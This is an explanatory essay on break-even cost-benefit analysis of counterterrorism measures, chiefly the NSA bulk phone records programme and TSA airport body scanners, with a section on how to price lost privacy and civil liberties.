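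Not everyone accepted this. The introduction to Mueller and Stewart's paper, reprinted in the blog post *Metadata* (2014), contrasts two court rulings from December 2013. Judge Richard Leon found that the programme was probably unconstitutional and noted that the government had not cited a single imminent attack that the programme had stopped. Eleven days later, Judge William Pauley upheld the programme and wrote that its effectiveness "cannot seriously be disputed", because the government had described several successes. The Heritage Foundation's *Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act and Metadata Collection* also defended it, crediting improved US success against terrorist plots to intelligence capabilities that "include but are not limited to" the bulk phone records. That may be true of the capabilities as a group, but we can't infer from it how much less successful the US would have been without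 the phone records.

### Working back from $33.3 million

Mueller and Stewart call their assumptions about the programme's effectiveness generous. Threatpost reports the resulting threshold but not the loss, attack rate or risk reduction used to calculate it, so readers cannot work out the individual inputs. The threshold equals the product of the three, because a programme worth at most $33.3 million a year prevents $33.3 million of expected loss a year.

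The table applies this to four of the losses Mueller and Stewart used in their work on homeland security. The combinations are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The last column assumes that the phone records would stop one attack in ten.

| Loss per attack | Attacks the programme must prevent | Attacks needed without it, if it stops 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 3 years | 3.3 a year |
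| $500 million (Boston, 2013) | 1 in 15 years | 1 in 18 months |
| $5 billion (London, 2005) | 1 in 150 years | 1 in 15 years |
| $200 billion (11 September) | 1 in 6,000 years | 1 in 600 years |

The simplest guess is that they credited the programme with preventing one $100 million attack every three years, but preventing one attack like the Boston Marathon bombing every 15 years would fit equally well.

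For attacks of these two sizes, the assumption does look generous. The programme had been running for about seven years when Snowden revealed it, so at $33.3 million a year it should have prevented about $233 million of losses, equal to two or three of the smaller attacks or roughly half of a Boston bombing. The public record contained one serious plot, which the authorities discovered by other means, and one money transfer.

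Econlib's *NSA Surveillance* values finding one terrorist at $100 million. It multiplies a $1 billion loss by 50 percent and then by 20 percent, using the second figure because many would-be terrorists never act and the government often fails to prevent particular crimes. At that value, the phone records would be worth $33.3 million a year if they led investigators to one terrorist every three years whom they would otherwise have missed.

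Defenders of the programme can make a better case with the last row of the table. One attack like 11 September every 32 years gives an expected annual loss of $6.25 billion, as in the earlier calculation. A programme that removed 0.53 percent of that risk would be worth $33.3 million a year, and one that removed 2 percent would be worth $125 million. Nobody could tell from seven years of case records whether a programme had reduced the risk of such a rare event by 2 percent or not at all.

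This defence has two weaknesses. First, the $6.25 billion figure comes from the years before 2001, so it does not account for the other security measures that followed. If those measures had already removed 90 percent of the risk, the phone records would have to remove 5.3 percent of the remaining risk to be worth $33.3 million. Second, defenders must explain why bulk collection would stop attacks that other methods would not. The government argued that with bulk collection it could have located Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 11 September hijackers, before the attacks. But the NSA already had al-Mihdhar under surveillance, and the review group thought that the government could readily have used other methods to get the information that bulk collection provided, and in time. If the review group is right, the programme adds little protection against either large or small attacks.

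### The costs that count towards the threshold

Mueller and Stewart accept that the programme's direct cost may have been quite low. But the $33.3 million is a limit on the full cost, which also includes searching and analysing the records, following up the resulting leads, the other work investigators could have done with that time, and the loss of privacy.

Following leads can be expensive because most of them are false. In *Chasing Ghosts*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) report that the US government was pursuing more than 5,000 tips and leads a day from all sources, work that FBI agents called "ghost-chasing". They estimate that the total after 2001 exceeded 10 million, and that at most one in 10,000 pointed to a real threat.

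They assume that an average lead takes two days to investigate. If an investigator costs $1,000 a day, following 10,000 leads costs $20 million. If phone records produced false alarms at the same rate, finding two real threats a year from them would cost $40 million in investigators' time, which is already over the threshold. Leads from phone records might be better or worse than the average tip, and an agency defending the programme would need to know which.

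The direct cost may not have been low either. Mueller told Marketplace (2015) that the programme cost more than $100 million a year, three times the threshold. He offered only a range, which he reached by estimating what phone companies spend on gathering and storing their billing records and adding something for the NSA's analysis. This is a reasonable guide to what it would cost the NSA to store the same records. But the companies' own spending shouldn't count as part of the programme's cost, because they need the records for billing and would spend the money anyway.

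Mueller and Stewart include privacy in the full cost without putting a price on it. Their 2013 article had left it out, and Econlib (2013) pointed out that this biased the result against their own conclusion. The $33.3 million threshold is roughly 10 cents for each of the about 320 million people who lived in the United States in 2014. If the average person's loss of privacy was worth more than 10 cents a year, the programme would not be justified even if it cost nothing to run.

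This is the most persuasive part of the argument because it doesn't require knowing the secret budget. Someone could still reject it by claiming that the programme prevented much larger losses, or that people lose nothing when a computer stores a record that no official ever reads.

### What the successor programme cost and found

Congress ended bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Under the programme that replaced it, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to particular suspects. In 2018 the agency deleted the records it had obtained since 2015, after discovering that it had no authority to receive some of them, and in 2019 it shut the programme down (Landau and Lubin, 2020, *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value*).

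A 2020 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, finally provided a cost. Two board members, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, put the total at $100 million "at a minimum", including payments to the phone companies and running costs. Over four years, that is at least $25 million a year.

The $33.3 million is a justifiable cost only for a programme that prevents that much expected loss each year, or $133 million over four years, so the successor does not pass merely because its $25 million is lower. Government Executive's *The Costs of Spying* (2020) reports that the successor gave the FBI information it did not already have only twice. In one case the FBI looked into a person and took no further action. In the other it opened an investigation, the only significant one that the programme produced.

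That investigation therefore has to account for nearly all of the benefit. It would have been worth $100 million if, for example, it had a 20 percent chance of preventing an attack like the Boston bombing that nothing else would have stopped. If the chance was 1 percent, the investigation was worth $5 million, and the highest justifiable cost of the programme was $1.25 million a year. The public version of the board's report does not disclose the investigation's subject or outcome, so outsiders can't say what the chance was. Bamzai and Nitze, who had access to the classified details, concluded that the programme was not worth its cost.

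The $25 million also covers only direct costs. The programme stays below the threshold only if the FBI's work on the leads and everyone's loss of privacy together cost less than $8.3 million a year, which is under 3 cents per US resident.

These results are only indirect evidence about bulk collection, which was a different programme in a different period. Landau and Lubin argue that changes in terrorism and in how people communicate had made phone records less useful. Someone who plans an attack alone has no accomplices to call, and messages sent through an internet app don't appear in a phone company's call records. The same records might have been more valuable ten years earlier, although in 2014 the oversight board split three to two over whether bulk collection had much value even then.

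Bamzai and Nitze also thought that a well-designed programme could succeed if Congress removed some of the restrictions in the 2015 law. With fewer restrictions, the NSA would probably find more leads. It would also obtain the records of more people who had nothing to do with terrorism, so the costs of false leads and lost privacy would rise.

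## Checking the inputs: two analyses of airport body scanners

Unlike the phone records programme, airport body scanners have published break-even analyses from both critics and the government, so readers can compare them input by input. Stewart and Mueller concluded that the scanners would have to stop more than one attack every two years to be worth their cost. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, estimated that they would have to stop one every 5.25 to 23.5 years. Much of the gap arises because the two analyses count different things as an attack.

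The scanners detect objects hidden under a passenger's clothes, including explosives without metal parts, which metal detectors miss. The TSA began installing them in 2008 and sped up the installation after the "underwear bomber" carried such explosives onto a flight to the United States in 2009.

### How Stewart and Mueller reached 61.5 percent

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners* (Stewart and Mueller, 2011) bases its cost estimate on TSA figures. The agency expected the first 1,000 scanners to cost about $650 million a year to buy, install, staff and maintain. It planned to have 1,800 by 2014, which would cost about $1.2 billion a year at the same rate.

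They put the loss from one destroyed airliner at between $2 billion and $50 billion, with a midpoint of $26 billion. The lower figure is roughly the value of 300 lives at $6.5 million each. The upper figure is a low estimate of the economic damage from the 11 September attacks, $42 billion, rounded up.

To estimate the risk reduction, they imagined a bomber who has to get past a series of obstacles. He has a 90 percent chance of evading each of ten security measures before boarding, such as intelligence work, the no-fly list and the checkpoint staff. Once he is on board, there is a 50 percent chance that passengers and crew fail to stop him, a 75 percent chance that the bomb goes off, and a 75 percent chance that the explosion brings down the aircraft. Multiplying these probabilities gives him a 9.8 percent chance of success.

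They then assumed that scanners have a 50 percent chance of defeating him at each of three stages. A scanner might catch him at the checkpoint, force him to use a less reliable detonator, or make him carry a smaller bomb. He gets past all three one time in eight, so his chance of success falls by 8.6 percentage points, from 9.8 to 1.2 percent. Because the inputs were uncertain, Stewart and Mueller used a range of 5 to 10 points for this drop, with a midpoint of 7.5.

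The break-even rate is then $1.2 billion ÷ ($26 billion × 0.075), or 61.5 percent a year.

Stewart and Mueller also ran a simulation that drew the loss and the risk reduction at random from their ranges. For a 90 percent chance that the scanners' benefits exceed their cost, there would have to be between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year. It is unclear why a government should want that much certainty, since they argue that governments should be risk neutral. A risk-neutral government would use the average result of 61.5 percent.

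### What the 61.5 percent counts

Stewart and Mueller define their probability as the chance of a *successful* attack without the scanners. But the 7.5 points come from a model of everyone who *attempts* an attack, most of whom would fail anyway. The 61.5 percent is therefore a rate of attempted attacks.

Over a century, it would mean about 62 attempts. Without scanners, about six of them would destroy an airliner. The scanners would prevent four or five of those six, or about one every 22 years. Dividing the $26 billion loss by the $1.2 billion yearly cost also gives about 22 years. Stewart and Mueller write that the scanners must deter or foil more than one "otherwise successful" attack every two years, which overstates the requirement by a factor of about thirteen. They made a similar mistake with the 1,667 attacks.

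Two years later, in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) changed the definition to count only attacks in which a bomber reaches the checkpoint undetected. From that point, scanners reduce his chance of destroying the aircraft from 25 percent to about 3 percent, a difference of 22 points. With an average loss of $25 billion, the break-even rate falls from 61.5 to 22 percent a year, or about one attack every five years. To break even, the scanners must save one airliner every 21 years, almost the same as before.

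Harper and colleagues call it an "enormous stretch" to expect terrorists to go from no successes in a decade to one every five years. But on their own figures, only a quarter of the bombers who reach the checkpoint would succeed without scanners, so the rate to compare with past successes is about one every 18 years, which is much less of a stretch.

### How TSA reached 5.25 to 23.5 years

TSA had been using scanners for three years when a federal appeals court ordered it in 2011 to consult the public about them. The agency's 2013 proposal contained no break-even analysis. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Report Card* (2013) gave the proposal 11 points out of 30 and said it read like an attempt to justify a decision TSA had already made. Commenters asked for a break-even analysis, and TSA added one to the final rule.

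In that rule, TSA (2016) put the cost at $204.57 million a year for 793 scanners. It considered five types of aircraft and assumed that a bomb would kill everyone on board. On a Boeing 737-700 with 138 seats, 80 percent of them full, about 110 people would die. Valued at $9.1 million each, those deaths come to about $1 billion, and the aircraft and emergency response add $79 million.

Multiplying the yearly cost by the break-even number of years between attacks gives the loss the agency assumed per attack. An interval of 5.25 years implies a loss of about $1.1 billion for the 737-700, and 23.5 years implies about $4.8 billion for the much larger Airbus A380. This check is useful when an agency publishes only its cost and its threshold.

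TSA's threshold is the number of destroyed airliners the scanners must prevent, so the comparable figure from Stewart and Mueller is their 22 years, not their 61.5 percent. The table makes this comparison for each loss at three costs. The middle column applies Stewart and Mueller's $650,000 per scanner to the 793 scanners TSA actually had.

| Loss from one attack | $205 million a year (TSA) | $515 million a year (793 scanners at $650,000) | $1.2 billion a year (Stewart and Mueller) |
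|---|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion (737-700) | 1 in 5.25 years | 1 in 2.1 years | 1 in 0.9 years |
| $4.8 billion (A380) | 1 in 23.5 years | 1 in 9.3 years | 1 in 4 years |
| $26 billion (Stewart and Mueller) | 1 in 127 years | 1 in 50 years | 1 in 22 years |

Stewart and Mueller's result of one prevented attack every 22 years falls inside the agency's range. This agreement is partly a coincidence, because they assumed a much higher cost and a much higher loss than the agency did, and the two differences nearly cancel when the aircraft is an A380.

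### Why the costs and losses differ

Stewart and Mueller's cost estimate is almost six times TSA's, partly because they priced a plan for 1,800 scanners and TSA ended up with 793. But their cost per scanner is also two and a half times as high. Between the proposal and the final rule, TSA cut its estimate of staff costs from $216 million to $117 million a year by counting only the hours officers spent operating scanners. It also averaged the cost over ten years, including 2008 and 2009, when it spent less than $45 million a year. TSA's estimate for 2015 to 2017 was about $236 million a year. That figure is better for deciding whether to keep the scanners, because TSA can't recover money it has already spent.

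Harper and colleagues complained that TSA had subtracted the cost of the metal detectors that the scanners replaced. TSA was right to subtract it, because the baseline is an airport that still uses metal detectors. The savings on equipment must be small, though, since a metal detector costs less than $2,000 and a scanner more than $150,000.

Both analyses leave out a cost that could be larger than any of these. If some travellers dislike the scanners enough to drive instead of flying, more of them will die on the road. Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate that earlier aviation security measures caused at least 500 extra road deaths a year, but they don't count any road deaths from scanners. TSA replied that it had seen no credible evidence that scanners reduced air travel. At the agency's own value of $9.1 million per life, about 22 extra road deaths a year, less than a twentieth of that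 estimate, would double the cost of the programme.

The difference in losses comes mostly from indirect effects. TSA counted only the deaths, the aircraft and the emergency response. It acknowledged that fear of flying could also damage the economy, so its analysis understated the scanners' benefits. Stewart and Mueller included such effects, and their average of $26 billion is probably high. They cite a RAND study that estimated a loss of more than $15 billion if terrorists shot down an airliner with a missile, the government closed US airspace for a week and people flew less for six months. Stewart and Mueller expected a smaller reaction to a bomb on a passenger, because airports could quickly tighten their screening.

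### When a scanner gets the credit

TSA's calculation divides the loss from an attack by the annual cost of the scanners. The result is a number of years, and the scanners break even if they prevent one attack in that time. The calculation doesn't estimate how well the scanners work. A prevented attack counts fully as a benefit of the scanners only if it would have succeeded without them.

By Stewart and Mueller's figures, a bomber who boards has only a 28 percent chance of destroying the aircraft, because passengers may stop him, the bomb may fail, or the aircraft may survive the explosion. Catching one bomber whom the checkpoint would otherwise have missed therefore prevents an average of 0.28 crashes. To prevent one crash every 5.25 years, the scanners would have to catch or deter one such bomber about every 18 months. For the A380, they would have to catch or deter one every six and a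 half years.

TSA lists four non-metallic bomb plots to show that the threat is real. The shoe bomber and the underwear bomber both boarded abroad, where TSA's scanners could not have caught them, and both failed. In the third plot, terrorists hid explosives in printer cartridges, and in the fourth they developed another underwear bomb. These cases are good evidence that terrorists want to use such explosives, but not of how many attacks scanners at US airports prevent.

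Gaps in coverage also make the scanners less effective. TSA had scanners at about 157 airports but listed 460 as regulated. Commenters pointed out that a bomber could look for a checkpoint without one. The agency replied that it puts scanners where the risk is highest. Stewart and Mueller assumed scanners at every airport, so combining their estimate of effectiveness with TSA's cost for a much smaller programme would be a mistake.

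### Did the scanners meet the threshold?

TSA did not answer this, and it had classified the results of its own study of how much scanners reduce risk. Harper and colleagues suggested getting around the secrecy by assuming that the scanners work perfectly and checking whether they would then be worth their cost. The classified details matter only if the scanners pass this test.

If scanners stopped every attack, TSA's break-even thresholds would be the rates at which attacks would have to succeed without them. In the nine years after 11 September 2001, when there were few or no scanners, no bomber destroyed an airliner that had left a US airport. If such attacks happened at random once every 5.25 years on average, the chance of seeing none in nine years would be 18 percent. At one every 23.5 years, it would be 68 percent. The record is therefore mild evidence against a rate of one every 5.25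 years, and almost no evidence about a rate of one every 23.5 years. But if scanners cost $1.2 billion a year and an attack caused only the direct loss of a 737-700, an attack would have to succeed every 0.9 years for the scanners to break even. At that rate, nine years without one would be almost impossible.

TSA argued that the lack of successful attacks supports the case for scanners. This is weak evidence, because there were no successful attacks from US airports before the scanners were introduced either. It's also uncertain how well the scanners work. Stewart and Mueller note that in 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, doubted whether a scanner would have detected the underwear bomb.

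TSA also left the loss of privacy unpriced. It said it had no way to put a dollar value on privacy and that no commenter had offered one, and it pointed out that the scanners now showed a generic outline instead of an image of the passenger's body. The agency quoted Circular A-4's break-even question in full but answered only the half about unpriced benefits, not the half about unpriced costs.

None of this stopped the rule. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2016) found that TSA had followed the required steps, and repeated the agency's thresholds without testing them. Opponents then argued in court that TSA had given too little weight to privacy and to the danger of driving. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their petitions, holding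 that TSA had responded adequately and deferring to its judgement on national security. The ruling let TSA keep its rule, but the judges did not decide whether the scanners were worth their cost.

### Is a threshold enough?

Before TSA published its analysis, *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro, 2009) had criticised the break-even analyses of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA. The paper identified key assumptions that the department had left implicit, and suggested how it could move towards estimating benefits and costs explicitly. If an agency publishes only a threshold, readers may assume that the measure meets it.

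Sunstein (2014), who had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, defends the method in *The Limits of Quantification* but accepts part of this criticism. He recognises the objection that, without upper or lower limits on the benefits, a break-even analysis may be little more than "a description or a hunch". One of his simplified examples, closely based on real practice, concerns airport scanners that cost $900 million. In it, the agency notes that a single attack could cost far more and concludes that the scanners are justified even if the chance of preventing one is very small.

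The smaller the loss from an attack, the higher the chance of preventing it must be for the scanners to break even. If an attack would cost $200 billion, a 0.45 percent chance is enough. The scanners would need a 19 percent chance at TSA's loss figure for an A380, and an 84 percent chance at its figure for a 737-700. An agency that says only that the required chance is "very small" leaves out the number readers need.

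The method works much better when someone has measured the harm. Another of Sunstein's examples is a rule to prevent rape in prisons, which costs $470 million a year. There are at least 160,000 cases a year, and the agency values preventing one at $300,000 to $600,000. Even at the lowest value, the rule breaks even if it prevents about 1,600 cases a year, or 1 percent. People can still dispute whether it will prevent that many, but they know how large the problem is. For bombs on airliners, the main uncertainty is how many attacks would happen without the scanners.

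The best defence of break-even analysis is that it shows people what judgement they are making. Sunstein quotes a Justice Department analysis of rules that give wheelchair users more space in public toilets. The costs exceeded the benefits that the department could price, so it worked out how much the remaining benefits, such as safety, independence and freedom from humiliation, would have to be worth to make up the difference. This came to just under 5 cents per use for toilets whose doors open outwards and about $2.20 for those whose doors open inwards, because the inward-opening ones cost more to alter and fewer people would benefit. Someone who would readily pay 5 cents might hesitate at $2.20, and the calculation lets them treat the two requirements differently.

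Some critics reject such numbers altogether. TSA quoted Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, who called it "ridiculous" to try to calm fear of terrorism by putting arbitrary numbers on the risk. Sunstein's general reply to such objections is that the government will spend a specific sum whether or not it states the trade-off. A break-even analysis shows what the decision to spend that sum implies about the probability of an attack.

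A measure can convincingly pass a break-even test without being the best choice. TSA considered using metal detectors first and sending only a random selection of passengers through scanners. It rejected this option because metal detectors would miss non-metallic bombs carried by the other passengers. That is a disadvantage, but TSA did not calculate a break-even threshold for this cheaper option, so readers can't tell how many more attacks the full programme would have to prevent to justify its extra cost.

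An analysis can go beyond a bare threshold by modelling the risk to estimate the expected annual loss. Stewart and Mueller cite a 2008 study by Willis and LaTourrette, of the research organisation RAND, that applied a probabilistic model of terrorism to a rule on travel documents at US land borders. Suppose a similar model put the loss from bombs carried by passengers at $500 million a year. At TSA's cost, the scanners would have to prevent 41 percent of that loss to break even, or 82 percent if the true loss were half as large. Readers could then compare these percentages with tests of the scanners.

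The result is only as reliable as the model behind it. TSA commissioned a model from Boeing to assess risks to aviation, and RAND evaluated it. According to Harper and colleagues, RAND found that the model had thousands of inputs, many of which nobody could estimate precisely, and that it assumed no attack could be deterred. RAND warned that the model's results could be completely wrong. A simple threshold with five visible inputs may be more useful than an elaborate estimate that outsiders can't check.

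### A checklist for readers

These questions apply to any break-even analysis of a security measure:

1. Does the baseline keep all the existing protections in place and leave out only the new measure?
2. What counts as one attack? It could be a plot, a bomber at the checkpoint or a destroyed airliner, and the threshold will be different for each.
3. Would the attack have failed anyway? If so, the measure gets no credit for stopping it.
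4. Do the cost and the effectiveness describe the same programme, with the same number of machines in the same places?
5. Which costs and losses are missing, and does each omission make the measure look better or worse?
6. What does the public give up besides money? The Mercatus Center argues that the government owes citizens an open account of how much security they gain by sacrificing other values.
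7. Does the conclusion survive if you replace the most doubtful input with a critic's figure?
8. Is there a threshold for each cheaper alternative as well?
9. Does the author give evidence that the measure meets the threshold?

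## Counting civil-liberties costs

An analyst can leave a civil-liberties cost out, assign it a dollar value, solve for the dollar value at which the measure stops being worthwhile, or treat some rights as limits that no benefit can override. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) left lost privacy out of its analysis of body scanners because it had no dollar value to use. Mueller and Stewart had no dollar value either, but they counted privacy as part of the full cost of the phone records programme.

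### Leaving the cost out

An analysis can safely leave out civil-liberties costs when a measure already fails on its direct cost, because adding another cost can't make it pass. In the railway terminal example, suppose the $5 million scheme removes only 10 percent of the $20 million expected annual loss. It then prevents $2 million of loss, which is $3 million less than it costs. If the guards also search bags, counting that intrusion only widens the shortfall.

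If the scheme removes 40 percent of the risk, its benefits exceed its costs by $3 million when privacy is left out. But if the bag searches cost each of the 10 million passengers 50 cents' worth of privacy, that adds $5 million in costs, and the scheme fails by $2 million.

Mueller and Stewart could safely ignore privacy when they rejected $75 billion of homeland security spending, because counting it would only have strengthened their case. But the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget might pass the break-even test, so privacy could change the result. If an attack like 11 September would otherwise happen every 40 years, and the FBI removes 90 percent of that risk, its work is worth $4.5 billion a year. The work is then worthwhile overall only if wrongful investigations, informants in lawful political groups and similar harms cost less than the remaining $1.5 billion.

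The phone records programme's direct cost may have been above or below the $33.3 million limit. If it was more than $100 million a year, as Mueller told Marshall-Genzer, the programme failed the break-even test even with privacy left out. If it was only $10 million, the result would depend on the value placed on privacy.

When a programme achieves almost nothing, officials can reject it without putting a monetary value on its benefits or its civil-liberties costs. *Data Collection Lessons of Cost-Benefit Analysis, Skepticism, and Legal Transparency* draws this lesson from the phone records programme, and treats intrusiveness that outweighs a programme's value as a reason to end it, even if the programme is legal. That comparison is harder to make for a programme that works.

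Leaving out civil-liberties costs can also distort comparisons between alternatives. Suppose the terminal could get the same protection from sniffer dogs for $6 million, without searching any bags. The $5 million bag-search scheme has a lower direct cost, but the dogs are the better choice if a search costs the average passenger more than 10 cents.

### Asking people what they would pay

People can't buy exemptions from security measures such as bag searches, so economists usually have to estimate the value of privacy by asking about hypothetical choices. RAND's *Security at what cost?* describes a British study that asked people about applying for a passport, travelling by rail and attending a major public event.

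The rail results appear in Potoglou, Robinson and colleagues (2010), *Quantifying individuals' trade-offs between privacy, liberty and security*. In September 2008, 2,058 members of an internet panel each considered eight sets of three imaginary train journeys. The journeys differed in cameras, searches, guards, waiting times, how many terrorist plots the authorities disrupted, and how smoothly the authorities handled an incident. Each also added between 75p and £3 to the fare. Respondents chose one journey from each set or said they wouldn't travel by rail under any of the conditions. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much extra people would pay for each change.

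| Change | Average extra fare people would pay |
|---|---|
| From no cameras to standard CCTV | £2.03 |
| From no cameras to CCTV that also identifies individuals | £3.10 |
| From no checks to hand searches of 1 in 1,000 travellers | £0.86 |
| From no checks to metal detectors and X-rays for everyone | £2.41 |
| From rail staff alone to rail staff, police, armed police and soldiers | £0.28 |
| From 1 to 20 plots disrupted every ten years | £4.44 |
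| From a 13-minute to a 1-minute wait at security | £3.13 |

On average, passengers would pay extra for surveillance cameras. If this is right, leaving civil liberties out of the calculation could make some measures look worse than they are, because it omits a benefit.

The £3.10 combines whatever people like about the cameras, such as feeling safer or being protected from ordinary crime, with whatever they dislike about a system that recognises their faces. The survey can't separate the two, so the figure can't be used as a price for privacy. An analyst who added it to an estimate of prevented attacks might also count some of the security benefit twice.

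Valuations also vary widely around the average. The paper's estimates imply that people earning at least £20,000 a year would pay about £2.50 to upgrade from standard cameras to ones that identify individuals if they were unconcerned about liberty, but about 37p if they were concerned about it and had studied beyond A-level, the British school-leaving exam. In the same income group, white-collar workers who weren't conservative would want about 89p off the fare to accept soldiers at the station.

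Income also affects how much people say they would pay. In Potoglou and colleagues' model, richer and poorer people like cameras equally, but people earning less than £20,000 would pay £2.55 for the advanced system and those earning more would pay £3.77. The richer group's preference counts for almost 50 percent more because each pound matters less to them. The same would happen in a survey of what people would pay to avoid surveillance.

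The answers were hypothetical, and the survey didn't state the basic fare. Tickets ranged from £14.90 for a day's travel in London to £179 for a return trip between cities, so an extra £3 could raise the fare by 20 percent or by less than 2 percent. It is also unclear whether highly distrustful people were more likely to refuse all three journeys. The text of the paper reports that they were, but the sign in its table of estimates implies that they were less likely to.

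Later research suggests that support for cameras extends beyond Britain. RAND's *Public Perception of Security and Privacy* describes a survey on train and metro travel, internet use and health records, which collected more than 26,000 responses across Europe in autumn 2013, a few months after Snowden's disclosures. *Public preference for data privacy* (2016) reports that respondents in nearly every EU country preferred some CCTV on trains and metros. This is a weaker finding than support for cameras that recognise faces.

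### Trading liberty for time

In *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003) measured a civil-liberties cost in minutes of waiting time. In spring 2002, soon after the 2001 attacks, they surveyed about 95 Harvard Law School students on whether airports should choose which passengers to search using a profile that included race and national origin, or screen everyone and make all passengers wait longer.

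Half the students read that the profile would never select them. Of these, 45 percent supported profiling if it saved them a 10-minute wait, 55 percent if it saved 30 minutes, and 74 percent if it saved an hour. The median student would therefore put up with a wait of between 10 and 30 minutes to spare other people from profiling. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $30, this comes to between $5 and $15 a trip. In the terminal example, 30 cents was enough to cancel the net benefit.

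The other students read that the profile *would* select them. Their support rose only from 50 to 56 percent as the time everyone else would have to wait went from 10 minutes to an hour. They seem to have been deciding whether they minded being singled out, with little regard for the time the profile would save.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge that law students probably care more about civil liberties than most people, so these figures probably don't represent all air passengers. A more general problem is that the students' answers had no detectable relation to how many deaths they expected from terrorism. If they were weighing liberty against safety, those who expected more deaths should have been more willing to accept profiling.

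Their estimates of the danger also showed what economists call an embedding effect, in which people give much the same answer about a part as about the whole. One group estimated how many people foreign terrorists would kill in attacks on aircraft over the next year, and another estimated deaths from all kinds of terrorist attack. The median answers were about 76 and 100, and the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly in statistical tests. If the effect extends to questions about privacy, someone might give the same price for their phone records as for all their communications. Adding up the prices from several surveys would then exaggerate the total.

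In a follow-up, *Hindsight-Choice Bias in Combating Terrorism* (2004), Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that more than half of respondents said their assessment of the risk had not risen after 11 September. Viscusi and Zeckhauser regard this as hindsight bias, since few people had expected such an attack. This is another reason to be careful with prices from surveys that require people to judge a rare danger for themselves.

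### Paying to keep privacy or being paid to give it up

The result also depends on whether researchers ask what someone would pay to avoid a search or how much compensation the person would need to accept it. People usually name a higher figure for compensation, partly because they can't pay more than they have and partly because they dislike giving up something they already own.

ASIS's *Parsing Public Support* (2010) reports that, in the passport part of the British study, respondents would accept DNA collection if the government took £19 off the price of a passport, then about £77.50. They would pay £7 extra for photographs and fingerprints. These figures show that people can welcome one intrusion and want compensation for another. They don't measure the gap between what people would pay for a measure and what they would accept as compensation for it, because the two figures concern different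 measures. If a country issued five million passports a year, the £19 would imply a cost of £95 million a year for DNA collection, excluding laboratory work.

The gap could easily reverse a break-even result. Suppose each passenger at the terminal would pay 10 cents to avoid a bag search but would want 60 cents to accept one. With 10 million passengers, the searches cost $1 million by the first measure and $6 million by the second. The scheme has $3 million to spare, so it passes by the first measure but fails by the second.

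How to measure the cost of a search to passengers depends on what they are entitled to at the start. If they can now walk through the terminal unsearched, the scheme takes something from them, and the natural measure is the compensation they would accept for losing it. If the operator already has the right to search them, an exemption would be something new, and it makes more sense to ask what they would pay for it. People often disagree about this entitlement, so an analyst should show both results.

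### Harms that the surveys miss

Security measures often harm a small group much more than everyone else. Among Viscusi and Zeckhauser's students who read that the profile would select them, 62.5 percent of white respondents supported profiling to save others a 10-minute wait, compared with 25 percent of non-white respondents. On a separate question, 41 percent of white students and 18 percent of non-white students agreed with making it easier for the authorities to read mail and email or tap phones to prevent terrorism. The samples were tiny, with only 16 non-white students in the group that the profile would select, but the gap is unsurprising given whom such measures have usually targeted.

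Suppose nine in ten passengers at the terminal lose 5 cents from a bag search, and the tenth loses $3 because the guards keep choosing people who look like him. The average loss is 34.5 cents, so the scheme fails. If the operator held a vote, or used the median passenger's loss, the scheme would pass easily. Even the average is accurate only if the survey reaches enough people from the group that suffers most. An analyst should therefore report that group's loss separately.

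People may also undervalue liberties that benefit them only indirectly. Someone who has never spoken to a reporter might not care whether the government stores call records. But they still benefit if a civil servant can call a newspaper about corruption without leaving a trace.

Surveys can capture part of this by asking what people would give up to protect others. Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis* that people suffer a real loss when a policy violates their moral commitments, and that agencies should measure that loss by what people would pay to prevent it. The students who would rather wait than have others profiled were expressing such a commitment. But nobody can put a sensible price on a scandal that stays hidden because a source was afraid to call a newspaper.

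Fear of surveillance can make people avoid calling a lawyer, a clinic or a journalist, which is known as a chilling effect. Researchers can look for this effect by comparing people's behaviour before and after they learn of a programme, using calls or searches on harmless subjects to allow for general trends. They then have to decide what each avoided call was worth. If 1 percent of the 316 million people in the United States each gave up one worthwhile call a month, they would forgo about 38 million calls a year. If each call was worth 88 cents, the loss would cancel the whole $33.3 million benefit that the phone records programme could have had.

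Surveillance can cost companies money too. A commenter on Econlib's post expected the NSA's programmes to make it modestly harder for US technology firms to do business abroad. The analyst should count lost profit rather than lost sales, since a firm that sells less also spends less. At a profit margin of 10 percent, $333 million of lost sales would use up the $33.3 million.

An estimate of this kind is hard to assign to one programme, because Snowden revealed several at the same time, and PRISM, which collected foreigners' emails, probably worried foreign customers more than the collection of Americans' phone records did. A foreign competitor may also gain the business that a US firm loses, but an analysis limited to US residents counts only the loss. Any secret programme might become public, so the possible damage is part of its expected cost, even if officials blame the leak. A 10 percent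 chance each year of a disclosure that would cost $1 billion in profit adds an expected cost of $100 million a year.

Another Econlib reader worried that officials would use surveillance to imprison people unjustly or persecute political opponents. A survey is a poor way to price this risk because people answer with today's government in mind. The NSA could keep phone records for five years, long enough for a different government to take office and use them. An analyst can instead treat serious misuse as a separate cost and estimate its yearly probability and the resulting loss, as for an attack.

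### Solving for the cost

An analyst who distrusts all these prices can work out how large the civil-liberties cost would have to be to cancel the measure's net benefit. Per person, it is:

*break-even civil-liberties cost = (yearly benefit − direct cost) ÷ number of people affected*

If the phone records programme had no direct cost, the formula divides its $33.3 million limit among the people affected, so the result depends heavily on whom the analyst counts. The groups below the first row are illustrative.

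| Who bears the cost | Number of people | Break-even cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every US resident | 316 million | 10.5 cents |
| One resident in 100 | 3.16 million | $10.54 |
| One resident in 1,000 | 316,000 | $105 |
| People whom officials investigate by mistake | 10,000 | $3,330 |

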